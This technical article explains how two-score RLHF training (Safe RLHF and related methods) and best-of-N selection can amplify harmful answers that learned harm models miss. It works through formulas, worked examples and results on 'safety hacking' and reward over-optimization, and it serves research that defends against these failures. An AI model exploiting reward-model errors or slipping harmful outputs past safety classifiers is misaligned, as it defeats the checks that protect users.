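# Harmful answers that learned harm models miss when a language model is trained to be helpful

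## Training one model on two learned scores

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. A later phase, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or harmful, so developers collect people's judgements, train a second model to imitate those judgements as a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

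Some developers use two scores, one that rewards helpfulness and one that penalises harm, because the two goals conflict on dangerous requests. Both scores are estimates, so a harmful answer can escape the harm penalty. If that answer also scores high for helpfulness, training may make it more common. How easily this happens depends on how developers build and combine the two scores.

### Learning a score from comparisons

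The general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then gather preference data and fit a reward model to it, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Last, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, because it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$.

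Preference data usually come as pairs. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that Meta collected more than a million such comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It ties the chance that people prefer answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) to the gap between their scores:

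$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose for prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the other answer. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

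This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five to every score doesn't change it. A reward model can therefore rank answers well without having any score that means "good enough", which is tolerable for helpfulness but a real problem for harm.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores become less reliable on answers unlike them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured this by training several policies to optimize the same reward model to different degrees, then asking people to compare their summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

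The standard brake is a penalty on drift. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract from the reward a term that grows as the policy departs from it:

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the *KL penalty*. The constant $\beta$ sets its strength. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy does loses about 0.23 points. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave the two usual reasons for the penalty, which are that it keeps some variety in the answers and keeps the policy within the region where the reward model is valid.

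The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not whether its answers are harmful. If the reference policy already gives harmful answers, staying close to it does not remove them, and a policy can give an existing kind of harmful answer several times more often with only a modest increase in the penalty.

### Two rankings and a label

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University set out the two-score design that has become standard. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of training to produce Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from the *Safe RLHF* objective and lists several successors, most of which change the constraint on harm or replace the reinforcement learning with supervised training.

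Dai and colleagues first changed ordinary RLHF at the annotation stage, by asking for separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. An annotator who must give a single overall preference has to decide privately how much harm to accept in a helpful answer, and different people will decide differently. In the new procedure, annotators first marked each question-and-answer pair safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when the team asked for one overall preference.

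The helpfulness score in this scheme does not account for consequences. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the companion dataset, gives the example of a user who asks how to make an illegal drug. Accurate step-by-step instructions count as both helpful and extremely harmful. Harm is judged from the question and answer together, so a good reply to a harmful question can count as safe. In the larger version of BeaverTails, annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 82% of the time but on the harm ranking only 61% of the time. A model trained on this data therefore learns from labels that contain a good deal of disagreement.

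The paper gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Answer B treats the question as an ordinary request for advice and gives a fuller, better organised reply. B ranks first for helpfulness and A ranks first for harmlessness. A is labelled "harmless" and B "harmful". The conference slides, *Safe RLHF* (2024), contrast this with conventional annotation, where a single overall ranking puts A first. That ranking is sensible, but it doesn't record that B did more of what the user asked. Two separate rankings keep this conflict in the training data.

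### The cost model's loss

Dai and colleagues fit the reward model $R$ to the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss. For harm they fit a *cost model* $C$, on whose scale higher means more harmful and anything above zero counts as harmful. Any learned scorer of harm is a *harm model*; a cost model is one whose score the training procedure tries to hold under a limit. A limit needs a zero point, and the ranking loss cannot supply one, so the cost model's loss has a second part:

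$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w\, C(x,y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l\, C(x,y_l))\big]$$

In the harm data, the "winner" $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer, so in the serial-killer example B is the winner in both datasets. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for an answer that annotators marked harmful and $-1$ for one they marked harmless. The first part of the loss trains the cost model to rank answers by harmfulness, and the second pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret the second part as further Bradley–Terry comparisons, against an imaginary answer that is exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

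An invented example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the cost model gives B, the harmful answer, a cost of 2 and A a cost of −1. The order and both signs are right, and the loss for this pair is about 0.49. If both costs fall by 3, B has a cost of −1 and A has −4. The ranking part of the loss doesn't change, because the gap is still 3, but B's negative cost now wrongly marks it as safe. Only the sign part penalizes this mistake, raising the total loss to about 1.38.

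Across the three rounds, the fitted cost models ordered 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. They correctly labeled 95.6% of answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Label accuracy dropped when prompts that researchers had written to break the model were added. By then the answers also came from a newer model, and the paper does not separate the two possible causes.

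### A limit on cost, and a multiplier that enforces it

Dai and colleagues would have liked to maximise reward while keeping the cost of *every* answer at or below zero. They found this hard to do with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0, \qquad J_R = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d$$

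Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and the averages are over prompts and the policy's own answers. The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the later two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower.

A constrained problem of this kind has a standard treatment, the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight can change:

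$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*. Training alternates between two moves. In the first, the policy takes a step towards answers with a higher combined score. Leaving aside some technical terms, and after the paper's normalisation, that score for an answer is

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

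Reward and cost have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, while cost has three quarters of the weight at $\lambda = 3$. The KL penalty keeps the same strength throughout because the method puts half of it into the reward and half into the cost before dividing by $1+\lambda$. But each round uses the model from the previous round as its reference policy, so the policy can move further over three rounds than it would in a single round under the same penalty.

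In the second move, the multiplier responds to the average cost:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

The training program estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs. In the last two rounds the step size $\alpha$ was 0.04, so with $\lambda$ at 1, a single update raises $\lambda$ by about 4% if the average cost is one point over the limit and lowers it by about the same amount if the average is one point under. Since $\lambda$ is the weight on cost, training puts more emphasis on avoiding harmful answers when the average is over the limit and more on helpfulness when it is under.

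This loop measures harm only through the cost model's scores. If the cost model mistakenly gives a harmful answer a cost of −1, the term $-\lambda C$ becomes a small bonus instead of a penalty, and the answer also lowers the average cost that controls $\lambda$.

### Other ways to combine two scores

Safe RLHF is one of several ways to combine the two scores. The simplest alternative fixes the weight $\nu$ in advance and uses $R - \nu C$ as the reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100 and judged all of them inferior to the moving multiplier. For Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues used the safety score as the reward if the prompt carried a risk tag or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies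 helpfulness by safety. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is.

A multiplier, a gate and a product work quite differently when the harm model flags an answer. They differ much less when the harm model rates a harmful answer as harmless. The gate then gives the answer its full helpfulness score if the prompt is untagged, and the product does so for any prompt.

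### Four outcomes of a harm judgement

An answer is either harmful or not, and a harm model either flags or accepts it, which gives four cases. We can roughly estimate the size of each from the threshold of 0.15 used in Llama 2. On Meta's safety test set, this threshold had a precision of 0.89 (89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe) and a recall of 0.55 (it flagged 55% of the unsafe answers). Touvron and colleagues give no counts for this test, but based on their figures, about 44% of the answers in the safety dataset were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, 1,000 answers would divide as follows:

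| | Harm model flags the answer | Harm model accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is harmful** | caught harm: about 242 | *missed harm*: about 198 |
| **Answer is harmless** | false alarm: about 30 | correct acceptance: about 530 |

*Missed harm*, the top right cell, is a harmful answer that the harm model scores as acceptable (a false negative). In this reconstruction it makes up 27% of everything the harm model accepts, a share called *contamination* below. The exact figure depends on the assumed mix, so it deserves little weight. The share of unsafe answers that got past the threshold, 45%, does not depend on that assumption. On prompts with a risk tag, the policy received the safety score whatever its value, so the threshold mattered only on the other prompts, where a missed answer was scored on helpfulness alone. False alarms instead push a model towards over-refusal, the habit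 of turning down harmless requests.

A harmful answer can survive training even when the harm model scores it correctly. Suppose an answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, where a cost above zero means the answer is harmful. At $\lambda = 1$ it still beats a safe answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, by 1.5 to 1 before the KL penalty. A more accurate harm model helps when harm is missed, but it may do nothing when the objective favors an answer already scored as harmful. A count of a model's harmful answers doesn't distinguish between these two failures. That requires the harm model's score for each of those answers, which few evaluations report.

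Most of the counts come from *red-teaming*, deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a model give harmful answers. Developers use it to test models and to gather training material. From the second round of Safe RLHF onwards, Dai and colleagues attacked their latest model and added to the training set the kinds of prompt that had worked. Two public benchmarks, both from 2024, make results easier to compare between models. HarmBench measures how often a model carries out a fixed set of harmful requests under a given method of attack. It relies mainly on a trained classifier to judge the answers. StrongREJECT measures how useful a model's answers to forbidden questions would be to an attacker. Its automated grader gives refusals no credit and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

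## How maximising helpfulness selects the harm that the harm model misses

Developers usually test a harm model on answers that a policy already gives. Training for reward then changes how often the policy gives each answer, so a miss rate measured before training can be very inaccurate by the end of it, even though the harm model is no worse.

### The answers that training favors

In the form that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives the Safe RLHF problem, the KL penalty counts entirely against the reward. With the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed, the best policy for a prompt $x$ is the one that maximises

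$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has a well-known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. No policy scores higher than $\pi^*$, because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

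So each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and shrinks with learned cost. Now compare a missed harmful answer $m$ with a safe answer $s$ to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(m)}{\pi^*(s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{R(m) - R(s)}{\beta}\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\,[C(m) - C(s)]}{\beta}\right)$$

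If the cost model gives both answers the same cost, the last factor is 1 for every value of $\lambda$. A heavier penalty therefore doesn't affect the choice between them, which depends only on the reward gap.

Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's answers to some prompt are missed harm and the other 99% are safe, with equal learned costs. Suppose also that the missed answers lead by 2 points of reward and that $\beta = 0.5$. Their odds then rise by a factor of $e^{4} \approx 54.6$, and their share becomes

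$$\frac{0.01 \times 54.6}{0.01 \times 54.6 + 0.99} \approx 0.36$$

The share rises from 1% to about 36%. This result is calculated from assumed numbers, not measured on any model. It is very sensitive to $\beta$, and would be 7% at $\beta = 1$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.25$. The policy that gives 36% has a KL divergence of only about 1 nat (the unit when the logarithm is natural) from the reference policy.

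The effect of the penalty is clearer when the cost model catches some of the harm. In the next invented example, safe answers have a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, missed harm has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, and caught harm has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2. As before, $\beta = 0.5$.

| | Safe | Caught harm | Missed harm | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 79.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% | −0.40 |
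| Optimum at $\lambda = 0$ | 6.4% | 89.1% | 4.5% | 1.67 |
| Optimum at $\lambda = 1$ | 58.0% | 2.0% | 40.1% | −0.94 |
| Optimum at $\lambda = 3$ | 59.1% | 0.0% | 40.9% | −1.00 |

The penalty almost eliminates caught harm at $\lambda = 1$. But much of the probability it removes from caught answers moves to the missed ones, because they are just as helpful and carry no penalty. The policy at $\lambda = 3$ is the safest of the four according to the cost model's scores.

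Exact cancellation requires the two answers to have equal costs, and real cost models rarely assign equal costs. If the missed answer has a cost of −1 and the safe one a cost of −3, the cost model gets the missed answer's sign wrong but still ranks it as more harmful than the safe one, so raising $\lambda$ still helps. But if the missed answer has the lower cost, raising $\lambda$ makes it more common.

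Dai and colleagues' implementation of Safe RLHF also divides the combined score by $1 + \lambda$, so when the two answers have equal costs, the odds are multiplied by $\exp(2[R(m) - R(s)]/\beta(1+\lambda))$. In the two-answer example, the missed harmful answer's share is 36% at $\lambda = 1$ and 7% at $\lambda = 3$. The larger multiplier lowers this share by weakening the effect of reward on all answers, including safe and useful ones. It can bring the share back towards its original 1% but not below it.

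This analysis describes the optimum, and real training runs stop short of it. A policy also learns only from the answers it samples during training, so it may never encounter a kind of missed harm that appears once in a million answers. The formula gives the direction in which the objective pushes the policy, but experiments are needed to measure how far the policy moves.

### What was already known about optimising one score

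Researchers studied the one-score version of this problem first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed so many judgements that collecting them from people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the large model. With more optimisation, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

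Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, which is about 4.5 nats for N = 256. Reinforcement learning moved the distribution much further to reach the same proxy score. But plots of the true score against the proxy score looked similar for the two methods, although the true score peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning. This is the main reason to think we can learn something about training from best-of-N experiments, which take little compute. The evidence comes from experiments that optimised a single proxy score.

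They found that a stronger KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same path, much as ending the run early would have, and did not improve the trade-off between drift and true score. They warn that this finding could depend on their training settings.

The problem remains even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs.

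More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true improvement that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fit this form closely. By this formula, when data is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow with $\log M$, since a policy that drifts further than its data supports risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

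How the reward errors are distributed matters as much as their average size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme overestimates are not very rare. A policy can then get a very high average reward by giving a few extremely overrated answers, even though its KL divergence from the reference policy is tiny and its answers are no better overall. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving the policy.

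Kwa and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the most extreme failure is less likely. But they think real errors probably violate the independence condition, and missed harm violates it by definition, because the combined score $R - \lambda C$ is too high specifically for harmful answers.

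### Safety hacking

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, bring the harm model into this picture. They study a common way to use two scores when a finished model answers a user:

1. Sample N answers from a fixed policy.
2. Discard the answers that the harm model rejects.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest reward, or no answer if none remain.

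*Safety hacking* means returning an answer that passes the learned safety test but is unsafe. For this to happen, the harm model must let some harmful answers through (*contamination*), and the reward model must then rank one of them above every safe answer in the pool. *Amplification* is the increase in missed harm caused by this ranking. The procedure only chooses among samples and doesn't train a policy.

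Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that one sampled answer is safe, accepted and has a reward above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the chance that it is missed harm with a reward above $t$. For any threshold $t$, Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of safety hacking is at least

$$(1 - \Psi_A(t))^N - (1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t))^N$$

This is the chance that no safe accepted answer scores above $t$ while at least one missed answer does, in which case the missed answer must win. Reversing the roles gives an upper bound, again for any threshold:

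$$1 - (1 - \Psi_B(t))^N + (1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t))^N$$

The chance of safety hacking depends on which kind of answer gets the highest rewards. If no safe answer scores above some threshold and 1% of samples are missed harm that scores above it, the chance is at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. If instead 5% of samples are safe answers above the threshold and only 0.01% are missed harm above it, the chance at N = 100 is at most 1.6%.

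The paper's limit result shows that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if some rising threshold $t_N$ satisfies $N\Psi_A(t_N) \to 0$ and $N\Psi_B(t_N) \to \infty$. This means that the expected number of safe answers above the threshold goes to zero, while the expected number of missed harmful answers above it grows without bound. If the reward model's errors are roughly normal in the upper tail and true rewards lie in a bounded range, the condition holds when the errors are more spread out on missed harmful answers than on safe ones. The selected answer is then almost certain to be a missed harmful one at large enough N, even if such answers are rarer and less helpful on average than safe ones.

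A corollary shows that best-of-N can return a harmful answer even when the harm model and the reward model both have arbitrarily small root-mean-square errors. Take a prompt with two possible answers, one safe and one harmful, where the harmful one has probability $\varepsilon$ and the harm model just barely accepts it. The two answers have the same true reward, but the reward model overrates the harmful one by a small amount $\xi$. Best-of-N then returns the harmful answer whenever it appears among the $N$ samples, which happens with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$. The root-mean-square errors are $b\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the harm model, where $b$ is its acceptance threshold, and $\xi\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the reward model, so both shrink towards zero as $\varepsilon$ does. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, about 30,000 samples give a 95% chance of returning the harmful answer.

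This example is constructed to be a worst case. It proves that average accuracy can't guarantee safety under heavy selection, but real reward models may not fail this badly. The example also depends on best-of-N using only the order of the scores, so that even a tiny lead decides which answer is chosen. In KL-regularised training, the size of the lead matters too. At $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of 0.01 raises the odds of the harmful answer by only 2%.

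### A toy problem where the average is misleading

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on a simulated problem. The harm model accepted 39% of answers that were safe and 1% that were harmful (the missed harm), and rejected the remaining 60%, which were all harmful. The true reward was 0.8 for safe answers and 0.2 for missed harm. The reward model added random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for missed harm.

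Missed harm made up 2.3% of the returned answers at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Choosing at random among the accepted answers produced no such rise, so a larger pool alone does not cause it. When missed harm had the same error spread as safe answers, its share fell to zero by N = 32. With an intermediate spread of 0.6, its share was 69.7% at the largest N.

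The same simulated scores can also go into the formula for the training optimum. For a normally distributed score with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ is $\exp(\mu/\beta + s^2/2\beta^2)$. If all accepted answers have the same learned cost, the share of missed harm among them moves from 2.5% before training to 2.2% at $\beta = 1$, 5.0% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.5% at $\beta = 0.2$. Training slightly reduces missed harm when $\beta$ is above 0.8, because the higher average reward of safe answers outweighs the wider spread of rewards among harmful ones. Below 0.8, the spread matters more and missed harm increases. This too is a calculation, and developers could choose a $\beta$ above such a threshold, but they have no simple way to know where it is.

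### The experiment with language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 893 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. They used 179 for calibration and 714 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, generated 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, served as the harm model and accepted answers with a safety score of at least 0.95. The reward model was Beaver-7b-v1.0-reward, the published helpfulness model from Safe RLHF. The HarmBench classifier judged which accepted answers were unsafe.

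The rate of missed harm rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. Both figures leave out cases where the harm model rejected every sample.

Sometimes this happens because every accepted answer in the pool is unsafe. Such cases became rarer as the pools grew and accounted for only 1.6 percentage points at N = 256. Another 11.7 points, and all of the increase, came from cases where the reward model ranked an unsafe accepted answer above a safe accepted one.

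They also replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma-2B, a guard model from Google, and saw the same pattern with a smaller rise, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors on these rates are 0.98 and 1.34 percentage points, so the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

Selecting the best of 256 answers increased missed harm only modestly, by a factor of about 1.5. In the worked example at the start of this section, missed harm became nearly certain because every missed answer had a two-point lead in reward, whereas in this experiment safe answers usually had the highest reward.

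Missed harm here means an answer that Llama Guard accepted and the HarmBench classifier labelled unsafe, and either could be wrong. If the HarmBench classifier flags too many of the full, confident answers that a helpfulness model scores highly, some of the increase in missed harm is an artefact. As another check, gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers for safety and usefulness together, and those grades also got worse as N grew. This makes it less likely that the whole increase is an artefact, but the combined grade also penalises useless answers, so it doesn't isolate harm.

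### Why another reward model reversed the result

The most informative test changed only the reward model. Wachi and colleagues kept the same answers, Llama Guard decisions and safety labels, but ranked the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B instead of Beaver. Missed harm now fell as N grew, from 9.1% to 6.8%. Changing the reward model cut the cases where an unsafe answer outranked a safe one from 11.7 points to 5.3. The cases with no safe option stayed at 1.6 points because they don't depend on the ranking.

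So strong selection for reward does not always amplify missed harm. The accepted answers with the highest rewards were disproportionately unsafe with Beaver but disproportionately safe with Skywork. A reward model like Skywork therefore acts as a second check on harmful answers that the harm model missed. This is not guaranteed to hold at larger N, because the theory depends on scores further out in the tail than 256 samples can reach.

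A plausible reason the two reward models differ is their training data, but Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation. The Safe RLHF reward model learns from rankings that ignore harm, so little in its training would lower the score of a thorough answer to a dangerous question. A general-purpose preference model learns from judgements in which people may already have preferred the refusal. If this explanation is right, separating judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm removes a safeguard that would have worked when the harm model failed.

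The Skywork result does not imply that developers should go back to a single mixed score, because it concerns a mixed-preference reward model used together with a harm model. Ji and colleagues trained one policy with separate reward and cost models and another on a single ranking that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the first policy's answers to the untrained model's 82.6% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the second policy.

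### The same split in a robot simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel in robotics. Its policy uses camera images and an instruction to propose N short arm movements, and a physics simulator scores each one for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate copy. The correct scores are therefore known, unlike in the language-model experiment.

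The team also separated violations that the scoring simulator missed from those that it predicted but that good progress outweighed. To isolate the misses, they allowed only movements with no predicted violation and picked the one with the best progress score. With random errors in the predicted positions of objects, the number of decisions that ended in a missed violation rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of that rise may occur because the count leaves out moments when no movement looked safe, and such moments become rarer as N grows.

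A rise in misses can be hard to notice because total violations may still fall. In their totals across all 60 tasks and all three types of simulator error, violations fell slightly, from 10.3% to 9.1%, as N rose from 1 to 75. With an accurate simulator, they fell to 4.5%. Selection removed more visible violations than it added hidden ones, but the simulator errors eliminated most of the benefit.

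### Limiting amplification without removing contamination

If the trouble comes from concentrating on a few high-scoring answers, an obvious remedy is to concentrate less. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration with a *coverage coefficient*. Let $\pi_{\text{acc}}$ be the reference policy restricted to answers that the harm model accepts. For a policy $\pi$ that chooses among those answers,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{acc}}(y)}$$

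The coefficient is 1 if $\pi$ simply picks accepted answers at their original frequencies, and it grows as $\pi$ piles probability onto a few of them. With $\kappa$ for the contamination under $\pi_{\text{acc}}$, the share of missed harm under $\pi$ differs from $\kappa$ by at most

$$\sqrt{(\mathcal{C}_\pi - 1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

This limit does not depend on N. In the worked example, the policy with 36% missed harm has a coefficient of about 13. Capping the coefficient at 2 would have kept missed harm below 11%.

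The paper's method for enforcing such a cap is *constrained pessimistic sampling*. It filters answers as before and clips their rewards to a fixed range. It then draws one at random with probability proportional to $\max(0, (R - \mu)/\beta)$, where $\mu$ is a number chosen so that these weights average 1. An answer's weight therefore grows in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially. With the numbers of the worked example and the same $\beta = 0.5$, missed harm rises from 1% to 5%, not to 36%. (The two methods measure drift differently, so equal values of $\beta$ are not quite equal strengths.)

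In the toy problem with $\beta = 1$, this method kept the rate of missed harm between 0.015 and 0.024 at every N. The protection weakens as $\beta$ shrinks, and the rate reached 0.15 at $\beta = 0.02$. With language models and the Beaver reward model, the method's rate stayed much closer to that of random choice than best-of-N's did.

The idea builds on earlier work with a single reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where the shortfall of best-of-N grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's error, until it reaches a ceiling. For training, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. This change also replaces the exponential factor with a gentler one.

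None of these methods can distinguish a missed harmful answer from a safe one. If the coefficient is exactly 1, missed harm stays at $\kappa$, because the harm model has already accepted those answers. Lowering $\kappa$ requires a better harm model, and average accuracy does matter for this. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 and 83% of answers accepted, the paper's bound limits contamination to 1.3%.

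Coverage control also weakens the effect of a reward model that favours harmless answers over missed harm. With Skywork at N = 256, constrained pessimistic sampling returned missed harm 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. A developer would therefore want to know which kind of answer the reward model favours before choosing a method.

### Do helpfulness scores favor unsafe answers?

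In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues plotted the reward model's scores for safe and unsafe test answers and concluded that reward is "not significantly correlated" with the safety label. If that is right, a policy trained to maximise reward should be no more likely to end up with unsafe answers than with safe ones.

But that finding covers all the test answers, whereas amplification depends on the small subset that the harm model accepts and that have unusually high rewards compared with other answers to the same prompt. In the toy problem, missed harm came to dominate even though its average reward was lower than that of safe answers.

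The two papers probably studied the same reward model. Ji and colleagues report a test accuracy of 78.13% for theirs, the same figure that Dai and colleagues report for the first-round Safe RLHF reward model, which the best-of-N experiment used. If so, this model's scores are not higher for unsafe answers overall, but among answers that Llama Guard accepted, its highest scores go disproportionately to unsafe ones. A correlation near zero is weak evidence that optimizing strongly for a reward model's score is safe.

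### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The best-of-N results come from choosing among samples of a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because each update changes what the policy samples next, so a type of missed harm that was rare at the start can become more common. The problem could also be milder, because reinforcement learning responds to the size of reward gaps and usually stops well before the optimum.

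Dai and colleagues report the most direct figures from a two-score system. Human annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's after three rounds of training. Missed harm is part of total harm, so even if training amplified it, it made up at most 2.45% of answers to those prompts by the end, far below the 36% in the worked example.

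Refitting the cost model between rounds may partly explain this result. Before each round, the team collected new answers from its latest model, had people label them and fitted a new cost model. Any missed harm that had become common in one round would then have appeared in the next round's labels, so the new cost model could learn to detect it. A developer who trained for just as long against one frozen cost model would not have that correction.

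Dai and colleagues do not report the learned costs of the answers that make up the 2.45%, so some of them may be answers that the cost model scored as harmful but the training objective still allowed.

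## Harm that an average limit permits

The limit in Safe RLHF applies to the average cost of the policy's answers, so low costs on safe answers can offset high costs on harmful ones. The cost model scores these harmful answers correctly, so the constraint needs to change.

### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues limited the average cost because reinforcement learning has no easy way to enforce $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer. Training estimates averages from sampled answers, and we can't tell from those whether all the other answers comply. A language model also gives almost any text some tiny probability, so no real policy would strictly satisfy the constraint. An average cost has the same form as the average reward, so the same training method can handle both.

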